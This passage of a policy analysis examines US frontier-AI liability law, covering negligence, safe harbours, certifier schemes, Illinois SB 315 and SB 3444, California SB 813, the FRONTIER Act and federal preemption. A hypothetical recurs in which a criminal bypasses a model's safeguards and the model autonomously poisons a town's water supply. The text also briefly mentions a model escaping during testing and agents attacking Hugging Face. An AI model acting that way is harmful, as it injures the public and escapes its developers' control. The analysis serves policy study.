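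A company can be negligent even if it follows common industry practice. In 1932 an American appeals court found the owner of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats lacked working radio receivers, though most tugboats at the time had none. Radios would have picked up the weather warnings. The court compared the low cost of a radio with the value of the cargo, much as the worked example compares $60 million with $100 million. A developer therefore could not defend itself merely by showing that its rivals also skipped a cheap and useful test.

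A developer's frontier AI framework could count against it in the same way. If the developer promised a bioweapons test, skipped it, and released a model that helped someone make a weapon, the promise would be good evidence that the developer knew about the danger and considered the test practical. The broken promise would not prove negligence on its own, because a company can set itself higher goals than the law requires. Illinois courts can also treat the breach of a law meant to protect life as evidence of negligence. They might do so with SB 315, though the clause ruling out private lawsuits under the Act could make them hesitate.

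A critical report from an outside auditor hired by the developer would be similar evidence, and a favourable report would help the developer's defence.

Kierans and colleagues expect liability to encourage better records. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough governance documents can reduce a company's liability and make the company easier to insure. But vague promises are hard to audit and give a victim's lawyer little to quote, so the fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from writing precise frameworks. A state that wants precise frameworks would therefore have to require them.

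### Four positions on frontier AI

The main American case for putting liability first is law professor Gabriel Weil's 2024 article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He would apply strict liability to advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity and require developers to carry insurance. His best argument is that a regulator has to decide which precautions to require, whereas a company that will pay for any harm has a reason to look for precautions that nobody in government has thought of.

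Weil also proposes that courts deal with the risk of disasters too big for anyone to pay for by awarding punitive damages, meaning payments beyond the victim's loss, in smaller accidents that revealed the same weakness.

The company in the earlier example can pay only $20 billion of a $50 billion disaster. Suppose that smaller accidents with the same cause each do $100 million of harm and are ten times as likely as the disaster, and that the monitoring system would cut their yearly chance from 5 per cent to 3 per cent. Punitive damages of $3 billion for each smaller accident would add $60 million to the $40 million the company already expects to save by using the system. That restores the full $100 million of expected savings, so the company buys the system.

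That award would be 30 times the harm done. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards above nine times the actual damages would be constitutional. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had not happened. The most serious objection is that Weil's method needs a warning accident, and some disasters may come without one. In that case, the company never pays for the risk it took.

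If a company cannot pay for a disaster and nobody can reverse it, people who favour advance regulation can argue that the time to act is before the model's release. Shavell's own conclusion about serious hazards supports them. But it is hard to know what to require. Ball argues that traditional regulators and standards bodies are unlikely to adapt fast enough. He points out that computing thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared would have missed these models, which were plainly at the frontier but get much of their ability from extra training at a late stage. He would regulate companies instead of individual models.

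Following formal rules can also lead people to overlook risks. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japanese nuclear officials and operators complied with procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge". Kierans and colleagues also think that strict documentation rules helped aviation software by reducing legal uncertainty, but aviation regulators had decades of crashes and near misses to learn from.

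The case for combining liability with safety standards rests on the economic models of Shavell and of Kolstad and colleagues. Kierans and colleagues support a version in which a federal body certifies safety practices and developers stay responsible for harm done by people who misuse their models. They compare these developers to nuclear operators, who remain liable if poor security lets an outsider cause damage. The combination costs more to run than either method alone, and it gives less protection if the law later weakens one half. Ball, for example, would protect certified developers from damages when customers misuse their models. His plan depends on certifiers demanding a higher standard of care in return, which he expects them to do.

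CCIA and other trade associations would rely mainly on general law. Their best argument is that existing law covers many harms that the frontier laws do not, and legislatures don't have to predict those harms first. State attorneys general relied on such laws when they sued OpenAI in October.

General liability law gives developers too little reason to guard against catastrophic risk if they could not pay for a disaster or if victims could not trace the harm to them. The associations' position also fits poorly with their objection to "liability without standards," because they are asking for more of it when they recommend negligence law over an audit mandate.

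## Should following a standard protect a developer from lawsuits?

If companies object to paying for harm when nobody has told them how careful to be, a legislature can offer some protection against victims' lawsuits to developers that follow a published standard or pass an outside check. The federal-equivalence clause in SB 315 is a different kind of safe harbour because it covers a developer's duties to the state, not claims for damages. Since 2025, proposals in California, Illinois and Congress have offered developers protection ranging from very little to near-total immunity.

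### A poisoned water supply

Suppose a criminal bypasses the safeguards of a developer's AI model and sets it to attack a town's water-treatment plant. Without further human help, the model takes over the controls and adds a dangerous amount of a cleaning chemical. Twenty people become seriously ill. One of them, a bus driver, loses $2 million in medical costs and future earnings. The police never find the criminal, so she sues the developer for negligence.

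The developer has a certificate from a private body that the state licensed to check AI models. The bus driver's lawyer has an internal email showing that engineers reported the weakness six weeks before the attack and managers delayed the repair until after a product launch.

If the law treats compliance only as evidence, the jury sees both the certificate and the email and decides whether the developer took reasonable care. Courts already work much like this, as the Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group, pointed out when opposing a stronger rule.

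Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the bus driver shows otherwise with evidence such as the email. She already has to prove that the developer was careless in a negligence case, so the presumption changes little unless the law demands unusually strong evidence to overturn it. The presumption could do more harm to a victim who has no such email, if a judge dismissed her case before she could ask for the developer's records.

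Under a cap on damages, the bus driver must still prove her case, but the cap limits what she can collect. Full immunity ends the case as soon as the developer produces the certificate, unless she can use the email to show that an exception applies. Some proposals make an exception only for intentional harm. Others add recklessness, which means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, or gross negligence, meaning carelessness far worse than the ordinary kind.

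Most injury cases end in dismissal or settlement, so these rules matter mainly because they affect how much a developer would offer to settle. The chances of winning below are invented to show this effect.

| Rule | Her chance of winning | Most she can collect | Value of her case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate is evidence | 50% | $2 million | $1 million |
| Presumption of reasonable care | 45% | $2 million | $900,000 |
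| Cap of $500,000 | 50% | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Immunity unless reckless | 10% | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Immunity unless intentional | Almost none | $2 million | Almost nothing |

### Ball's licensed certifiers

Ball proposes immunity with several exceptions, in return for passing an outside check. His plan works as follows:

1. A government commission licenses private bodies that write safety standards and can show technical competence and independence from the industry.
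2. A developer may choose to join one of these bodies, which audits it about once a year and certifies it.
3. A certified developer owes no damages under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, when other people misuse its models.
4. The protection lapses if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The private body can withdraw a developer's protection, and the commission can withdraw the body's licence.

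The bus driver would therefore have to show that delaying the repair for six weeks was gross negligence. She would not have to show this if the developer's own model had escaped during a test and attacked the plant, because Ball would leave developers liable for harm from their own use of a model. In a similar incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Ball mainly argues that AI will become a basic technology like electricity or the telephone network. A fraud victim cannot sue the phone company just because the fraudster used a phone, though an electricity company can owe damages if a badly maintained line starts a fire. He adds that negligence depends on which harms a company could reasonably foresee, and that it is hard to name an unforeseeable harm from human-level intelligence. He imagines a world of apes in which one finds a spring whose water gives the others human minds, and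 asks whether the seller should answer for everything anyone ever does with it.

The example is persuasive against strict liability but weaker against negligence, under which a careful seller would owe nothing. The comparison with utilities also supports his scheme only in part. Ball acknowledges that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, whereas his scheme is voluntary.

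His practical arguments are harder to answer. Victims tend to sue whoever has the most money. For example, the Chinese startup behind the AI agent Manus built it partly on an Anthropic model, so Anthropic would be the easiest target for an American victim even if the startup caused the harm. Developers that publish their model weights could face something close to strict liability, because a court could always find that developers with private weights had more ways to prevent misuse. A single bad ruling by a court with no expertise could disrupt the industry for months.

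Ball also suggests weaker versions. The immunity could apply only to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. Above that level, developers would get either a presumption of reasonable care or no protection. Another version would replace immunity with a presumption of reasonable care in every case, though he expects some developers would then decline to join.

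### California's retreat from immunity

Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored a Californian bill built on a similar idea. The first version of SB 813, from March 2025, offered much more protection than Ball's plan. The state attorney general would have designated private certifiers, and a company could have defeated a claim for injury or property damage by showing that one of them had certified the AI model or application at the time. The only exception was for intentional misconduct. The defence covered accidents as well as misuse, and protected companies that used a certified system as well as its developer.

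The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this an "immunity shield". Its example was a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. At worst, the certifier would lose its designation.

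The bill was also lenient about who could certify. The attorney general had to designate at least one certifier and could not change a certifier's plan. Each certifier would audit its own independence. Fathom estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the necessary expertise.

Chamber of Progress, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce all opposed the bill, as did consumer lawyers and children's advocates. Chamber of Progress, which later coined the slogan about liability without standards, opposed it even though it offered near-total protection in return for meeting standards. The committee recorded the group's opposition but not its reasons. TechNet wanted California to use established standards bodies instead of creating new ones, and worried that the industry would have too little influence. The California Chamber of Commerce criticised vague terms such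 as "heightened care". The quoted objections from TechNet and the California Chamber did not address the protection itself.

In response to the criticism, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption of due care. The presumption would benefit only developers, and a victim could overturn it with admissible evidence to the contrary. Legislators later dropped the presumption too, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. They rewrote the bill around a state commission that would write safety standards.

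The idea of giving audits some weight in court returned in July 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) set out an amendment under which an audit done to one of the state's published standards would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. TechNet still opposed the bill, partly because Ohio and Connecticut were developing their own schemes and companies could face conflicting rules. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that a seven-member commission could master every field that uses AI.

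Legislators removed the commission on 24 August, along with the instruction to write safety standards. The Business Software Alliance (2026) welcomed the change the next day but still opposed the bill, preferring standards from international bodies. So the associations helped defeat one plan for a state to supply the standards they say are missing, although they can consistently argue that a state is the wrong body to write them.

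Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September. The final text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations, private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one. The final text drops the immunity and the presumption and keeps only the clause about evidence.

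### Illinois considered immunity for the largest disasters

In the same session as SB 315, Illinois senators considered a trade much more generous to developers. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms". It defined these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused or materially enabled by a model. The harm had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

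A developer would earn the protection only if it published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, published a transparency report, and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. It would not need an audit. The developer would write the protocol itself, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and would only have to summarise "whether and how" it used outsiders to assess risk.

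There were also easier ways to qualify. A developer with a similar protocol could agree to follow the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or give a federal agency access to its models for testing, even if the tests did not find them safe. A developer that complied with another state's substantially similar safety framework would also count as complying. Most large developers already have to follow California's SB 53, so they might have received immunity in Illinois while doing almost nothing new.

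The bill's protection applied only to the largest harms. If the attack on the water plant seriously injured 99 people who each lost $2 million, the developer could owe $198 million under ordinary law. If it seriously injured 100, the developer could owe nothing unless the victims proved recklessness or intent. The delay in repairing the safeguards would not break the bill's condition about following the protocol, because that condition applied only before release.

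Liability is already weak for disasters that no company could pay for, and SB 3444 would have removed most of what remained. Gabriel Weil, whose own proposal would increase developers' liability, told Fortune (2026) that the bill's approach was "pretty indefensible" because it would have given developers near-total protection for meeting a weak requirement. OpenAI supported the bill, Tolomia reported in April (*OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI told WIRED that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, and none of the trade associations seems to have taken a public position.

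The Senate returned the bill to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The day before, senators had passed SB 315, a safety bill that OpenAI also supported even though it offered no protection from victims' lawsuits.

Another Senate bill, SB 3261, took the opposite approach. The bill, whose provisions NetChoice mistakenly attributed to SB 315, would have required a public safety and child protection plan from frontier developers and large chatbot providers. It would also have let members of the public report safety incidents to the attorney general, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026). Its opening findings included a statement that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, which a victim's lawyer could have quoted in a negligence case. The same Senate panel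 received SB 3261 and SB 3444 on 18 February, and neither has become law.

### What kind of safe harbour did the associations want?

The Consumer Technology Association complained in May that SB 315 "lacks a clear safe harbor", but it did not specify in its letter whether it wanted protection from civil penalties or from damages. The difference matters to victims because damages would compensate them.

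Protecting developers from penalties would do little harm to victims. Illinois could exempt a developer from penalties if it hired a competent auditor in good faith and the state later found fault with the audit. That would address the associations' best complaint about punishment, and the bus driver could still sue.

Protection from damages would not address that complaint. SB 315 adds civil penalties, so a developer immune from the bus driver's claim could still owe the state $1 million for a defective audit. The associations' slogan is therefore a poor argument for bills such as SB 3444, which would take away a victim's claim under ordinary law to solve a problem caused by a different kind of liability.

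### Professionals who rely on AI

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced a narrower federal proposal, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. It would protect a developer when its AI product makes a mistake while a professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, is using it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a description of the model and the instructions that govern its behaviour, and warn professionals about its known limitations. A developer that acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct would lose the protection.

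The RISE Act would not apply to the criminal's attack on the water plant. It could apply if the plant's consulting engineer had asked the model how much chemical to add and had trusted a wrong answer. The developer would be immune, but the bus driver could still sue the engineer, who should have checked the answer and probably has insurance. The Act's main advantage over SB 3444 is that an injured person usually keeps a claim against somebody who can pay, whereas when a criminal misuses a model, the only other defendant may be the criminal.

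The proposals differ most in what they ask of the developer:

| Proposal | What the developer must do | Protection from damages | When the protection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's plan | Pass yearly audits by a licensed private body | Immunity for misuse by others | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence |
| SB 813, first version | Get the model or application certified | Near-total immunity | Intentional misconduct |
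| SB 813, as signed | Nothing; audits are voluntary | An audit counts as evidence | Does not apply |
| SB 3444 | Publish and follow its own protocol, and report on each model | Immunity for the largest disasters | Recklessness or intent |
| RISE Act | Publish details of the model and its limitations | Immunity when professionals rely on it | Recklessness or wilful misconduct |

### Would certifiers be strict enough?

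How much the public gains from granting immunity depends on the standard developers must meet to get it. SB 3444 required a document that the developer wrote itself. Ball asks for "an elevated standard of care", but the private bodies would define it, with few rules about how. If a standard were too low, the public would give up its right to sue and get very little in return.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that certifiers competing for business would have a reason to lower their standards. Clients do sometimes change firms after a harsh report, as X did when it replaced a critical auditor under the EU's Digital Services Act. The committee also predicted that certified developers would do the minimum and stop looking for new dangers.

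Ball answers that the commission can revoke a lenient certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every company it covers. A careful developer would then avoid a certifier that also approved careless rivals. He calls this a "blunt instrument", and officials might hesitate to use it. If three of the five largest developers chose the same certifier, revoking its licence over one developer's failure could expose all three to lawsuits.

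Revocation also does not help people who are already hurt. Under the first version of SB 813, the defence depended on whether the model was certified on the day of the injury, so the bus driver would have gained nothing if her case had led the state to close the certifier the following month.

Insurers could provide another check, because an insurer that expects to pay the developer's damages has reason to assess the certifier and charge more if it is weak. This works only if the developer can still lose a lawsuit. A presumption or an evidence rule preserves that risk, but full immunity removes it. Insurance may also be hard to get. Ball recalls that in the 1980s makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to find cover because court awards had become so unpredictable.

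Limiting the protection to misuse by others is a better safeguard because it keeps developers responsible for their own experiments and their staff's conduct. But many catastrophic harms, including most attacks with biological weapons, would come from misuse, so many victims would still have nobody to sue.

A legislature could instead pay those victims from a compensation fund. Ball notes that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in American injury cases, because lawyers and administration take the rest, compared with an estimated 85 per cent in the federal programme for people injured by vaccines. That is a good argument for replacing lawsuits with a fund. But his outline protects certified developers from lawsuits without creating a fund, so it would give nothing to the victims of their ordinary negligence.

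### What the signed law settles

California's SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the law, an audit that follows an identified standard can help a developer in court, but it is not enough on its own to win the case. Failing to meet such a standard does not by itself make a developer liable. In the bus driver's case, the jury would see both the certificate and the email.

The clause refers to whether an audit took place, whatever its result. A developer that pays for an audit therefore creates evidence that either side might use. For example, a report that criticised slow repairs would help the bus driver.

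The Business Software Alliance asked legislators to go further and state that the absence of an audit could not by itself establish negligence, because companies might otherwise feel forced to buy audits to protect themselves in court. The signed text does not include that statement. A victim's lawyer could argue that a careful developer would have hired an auditor, and a court would have to decide how much weight to give that argument. The association is right that this puts some pressure on developers, but ordinary negligence law creates the same pressure whenever a sensible precaution becomes common.

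The association also pointed out that the law does not explain how a standard becomes "identified". The state agency has to convene working groups to help identify standards, and its criteria for verification organisations are not due until 2028. If the attack on the water plant happened in early 2027, the developer might have no identified standard to cite, and the court would have to judge its conduct much as it would have before the law.

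## Would licensed auditors and a national standard answer the objection?

Illinois required audits without settling who decides whether an auditor is competent, which method auditors should use, or how safe a model has to be. American governments have tried or proposed four ways of settling these questions. Virginia and Connecticut chose to study the subject first, and California chose to register auditors. Two proposals in Congress would license auditors, and the White House has relied on promises from six companies.

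### Studying audits first

CCIA held up Virginia and Connecticut as models when it asked Governor Pritzker for a veto. According to its letter, Virginia's SB 384 directs a state technology department to find out whether the state could set up independent verification organisations, which would assess AI systems against standards for preventing injury and property damage. The department has to examine:

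- the nature and size of the risks from AI
- whether objective ways of measuring them exist
- existing technical standards and methods of testing safeguards
- what other states do
- what it would cost to oversee the verifiers, and whether the state should license them.

These are sensible questions, but a study doesn't supply an auditor, a method or a safety standard. Virginia is also studying a harder problem than the one Illinois gave its auditors, who mostly check whether companies keep their promises and seldom have to measure how dangerous a system is. There will probably be few auditors to study before any mandate, because few companies have had a reason to pay for one.

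Connecticut is an awkward example for CCIA because, like NetChoice, the association tried to stop a bill that did what it now recommends. CCIA opposed the state's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a hearing on 4 March and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it on 7 May, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), warning that it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont signed the bill, and on 5 June CCIA recommended Connecticut's approach to Pritzker without mentioning the veto request. CCIA could consistently dislike most of the law and still approve of its study.

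### Registering or accrediting auditors

California's AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed in September, requires AI auditors to register. The register lets the public see who is selling audits. Being listed does not show that an auditor is competent, so how much the register improves audit quality depends on whether the state can reject applicants or remove auditors. Registration also does not give auditors a shared method.

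New York State Senate bill *S. 10373* (2026) would go further by adding a yearly outside check to the state's RAISE Act. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it on 15 May. Until 2029 a large developer could choose any verifier, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. A state office would have to write accreditation rules by July 2028, and from January 2029 developers could hire only accredited verifiers.

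This order suits a new profession better than a study does, because officials could read some early reports before deciding what to require of the people who write them. The office would also set the minimum contents of a report and the access verifiers must have, and review its rules every year. It could stop a verifier's staff from moving straight into jobs at a frontier developer.

The New York bill would also close several gaps in the Illinois Act. The verifier would check the developer's redactions, point out promises too vague to assess, and publish the summary itself. The state could inspect the full report. The maximum penalties would match those in Illinois. Each developer would still decide how much risk to accept, so the bill would not set a safety standard.

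### Federal licences

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined by two colleagues from each party, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July the same six members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

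Both proposals rely on licensed independent verification organisations. Under the June draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license them with a budget of $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft's audits would take place twice a year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) separates the compliance audit from an assessment of whether the developer's precautions are good enough.

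| | Illinois SB 315 | June draft | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $500 million a year | Revenue above $500 million | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Who licenses the auditor | Nobody | CAISI | Nobody | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
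| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the framework and the Act's other Section 10 duties | Compliance with the framework, and whether it is adequate | Compliance with the framework | Whether the framework, governance and safeguards are adequate |
| How often | Yearly | Twice a year | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

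The FRONTIER Act's spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that sells very little. A company with $100 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in recent spending on AI would need the federal audit but not the Illinois one.

Licensing under the FRONTIER Act would work as follows:

1. Within 180 days of the law's enactment, the Under Secretary writes rules for verifiers, including minimum requirements for their assessments.
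2. An applicant submits a plan that sets out its tests, metrics and methods, how it will keep them up to date, and the qualifications of its staff.
3. The Under Secretary grants a licence only if the applicant has shown that it is independent of the AI industry and every part of its plan is adequate.
4. A very large developer hires a licensed verifier, which sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time.
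5. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will correct any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
6. The Under Secretary revokes the licence if the verifier loses its independence, its methods become obsolete, or models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards. A verifier keeps its licence if it had warned of the problem and the developer ignored it.

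This is a good answer to the complaint that companies must hire auditors who do not exist. Developers do not have to hire a verifier until one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for a client. If nobody qualifies for a license, developers do not break the law by going without a verifier. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would also report every year on the number of verifiers and whether they could meet demand.

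The independence condition for a licence could limit the number of auditors. The large accounting networks sell other services to technology companies, and METR accepts free computing credits from developers. The Under Secretary would have to decide how far to allow such ties.

The bill answers the complaint about auditing standards less fully. Officials would set minimum requirements, but each verifier would propose its own method, so two verifiers could still reach different conclusions about the same developer. The compliance audit, the part closest to the Illinois audit, doesn't require a licensed auditor. Its auditors would follow "generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". This wording drops "standards" and so avoids the phrase NetChoice attacked in Illinois, but it still doesn't specify how many test records an auditor should sample. The federal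 auditor would at least have a right of access to staff and systems as well as documents.

### A federal definition of "safe enough"

Unlike the Illinois legislation, the FRONTIER Act contains a safety standard. A verifier would have to judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is.

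Suppose a model would bring $40 billion in benefits but could contribute to a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. If the chance of that pandemic is 0.1 per cent, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes. At 1 per cent, the expected harm is $100 billion and it fails. The threshold is 0.4 per cent, and nobody can measure such a chance closely enough to tell which side it falls on, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree. Bos asked Illinois legislators whether a 0.1 per cent chance would be acceptable. That question did not apply to SB 315, but it would be a fair one about this bill.

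The test also allows more danger from a more useful model. If the benefits were $200 billion, the same model would pass even with a 1 per cent chance of a pandemic, although the people who died might not be the ones who benefited.

The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks. This would partly meet TechNet's demand for national standards and make it harder for a developer to pass an audit by promising almost nothing.

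The FRONTIER Act's penalties could be far higher than those in Illinois, because each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that went 100 days without a required audit could owe $100 million, whereas Illinois could charge at most $1 million for a first violation. The Act also has no good-faith exception for a defective audit, so the associations' best complaint about punishment would be stronger against it than against the Illinois law.

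The bill's penalty clause covers failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access, or failing to publish its report, but not receiving a bad report. The Under Secretary's rules could still make some corrections mandatory. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order a suspension of the model's development or use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

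### What did industry dislike about the federal audits?

NetChoice had complained that Illinois had no process for certifying auditors. The June draft included one, but Patrick Hedger, NetChoice's director of policy, objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and said that the auditing and data-sharing duties could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records at risk (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Washington Examiner, 2026). NetChoice's letters on SB 315 had not raised this risk.

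The concern has some basis. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could ask for a verifier's full report and the material behind it, whereas Illinois guarantees the state only a redacted copy. Anyone who stole those reports from the government would learn about several developers' weaknesses at once. But the bill exempts the reports from public records requests, and it lets developers impose security rules on verifiers if the rules are "narrowly tailored" to protect secrets.

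Hedger's reference to entrepreneurs is less convincing, because the draft's audits applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, said the later bill would cover only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers more protection than developers. Victims of a catastrophe could not sue a licensed verifier that had assessed the model unless they proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This should bring more firms into the market, since one lawsuit after a disaster could bankrupt a small evaluator. But it also removes a reason for verifiers to be careful, so the threat of losing their licence would have to keep them careful instead. Victims could still sue the developer under ordinary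 law, which makes the Act nearly the reverse of the Illinois bill that would have given developers immunity.

### Promises at the White House

Under the September accord, six technology companies promised independent external audits, but they face no penalty for skipping them. The accord might give auditors some paying clients before the first Illinois audits, but a developer could choose an easy question for the audit and a friendly firm to conduct it.

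| Approach | Does it supply auditors? | Does it supply an auditing standard? | Does it supply a safety standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study first (Virginia, Connecticut) | No | No | No |
| Registration (California AB 1405) | It lists them | No | No |
| Accreditation (New York S. 10373) | Yes, from 2029 | Partly, through minimum contents and access rules | No |
| Federal licences (June draft, FRONTIER Act) | Yes, but not for the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit | Partly, through approved plans | Yes, but one that is very hard to apply |
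| White House accord | It may create demand for them | No | No |

The two proposals that would most improve the quality of auditors are still bills, and no government in the United States has yet adopted a method for auditing a frontier developer.

### Why do the associations want one national rule?

A frontier developer sells much the same model in every state, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule for the whole country. Illinois has about 4 per cent of the American population, but the audits it requires will cover how a Californian company tests models used nationwide. The associations would rather have Congress settle the question once than fight a new bill in each state legislature.

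In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. About $561 billion is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster AI adoption. CCIA's analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, and those cover far more than frontier safety. The $600 billion estimate therefore shows very little about the cost of auditing a few large developers.

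Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, made a more practical argument at a conference in Washington on 1 December. He said that states might define AI products differently, and that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) quotes him as saying that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the aim is a harmonised national approach.

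Conflicting duties like these are a good reason for a national rule. But the FRONTIER Act would preserve state laws that protect minors, so it might not resolve the conflict over age checks. The conflict over frontier safety is much smaller, since California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions and only Illinois requires an audit. The case for a national rule would be stronger if several states required audits with different methods.

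### How much state law would survive?

Congress has so far declined to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. President Trump's December 2025 executive order then created the AI Litigation Task Force and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already displaces state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to override state laws.

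Political pressure has worked better in at least one state. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told the Utah Senate leader in February that a frontier safety bill was "unfixable", and the bill died after passing a House committee without dissent.

The scope of preemption has narrowed with each version of the House proposal:

| Version | State laws it would displace | Effect on the Illinois audit |
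|---|---|---|
| June draft | Laws specifically aimed at the development of AI models, for three years | Displaced for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | "New substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting | Displaced, if the clause works as the sponsors intend |
| Trahan's outline, 19 November | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Stands if it is more protective |

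The draft's three-year freeze drew opposition from both parties. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court against state laws. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter". The Democrats who lead a House commission on AI said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance because it displaced so much state law.

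The Washington Examiner reported that the June draft would not override SB 315, but this is hard to reconcile with the draft's clause, because SB 315 regulates companies specifically for developing frontier models.

The FRONTIER Act's wording is less clear. Its sponsors aimed the clause at the California, New York and Illinois laws, but a court might read "new" as covering only duties that states create later. The clause also concerns duties on developers, so California's register of auditors might remain in force.

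When a national standard takes effect matters as much as what it says. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observed that the federal plan depends on test methods and certified assessors that do not exist yet, much as the trade associations had said of Illinois. But the institute drew the opposite conclusion, warning that overriding state law before they exist could leave a period with no working rules. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, AVERI, a think tank that promotes outside audits, called the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal proposal to date and asked Congress to keep state laws until their replacements are ready.

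If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 July 2027 and displaced state laws at once, the Illinois audit duty, due to start on 1 January 2028, would never begin. The federal compliance audit would start in July 2028. The Under Secretary's licensing rules would be due by 28 December 2027, and if the first licence followed six months later, very large developers would have until mid-2029 to hire a verifier. If officials were slow to license anyone, the duty to hire a verifier could be delayed indefinitely.

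Trahan's outline would avoid this problem through "floor preemption", in which a federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws stand. She had not released the full text by the end of November. A floor would protect the Illinois audit, but it leaves open how to compare the two laws. The Illinois audit covers more duties, including the ban on misleading statements, while the federal law would give auditors wider access and impose larger penalties. If a court compared the laws clause by clause, a developer might need one audit with an extra chapter for Illinois. That would add only a modest burden, but it would not give the associations the single rule they want.

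### The new Congress

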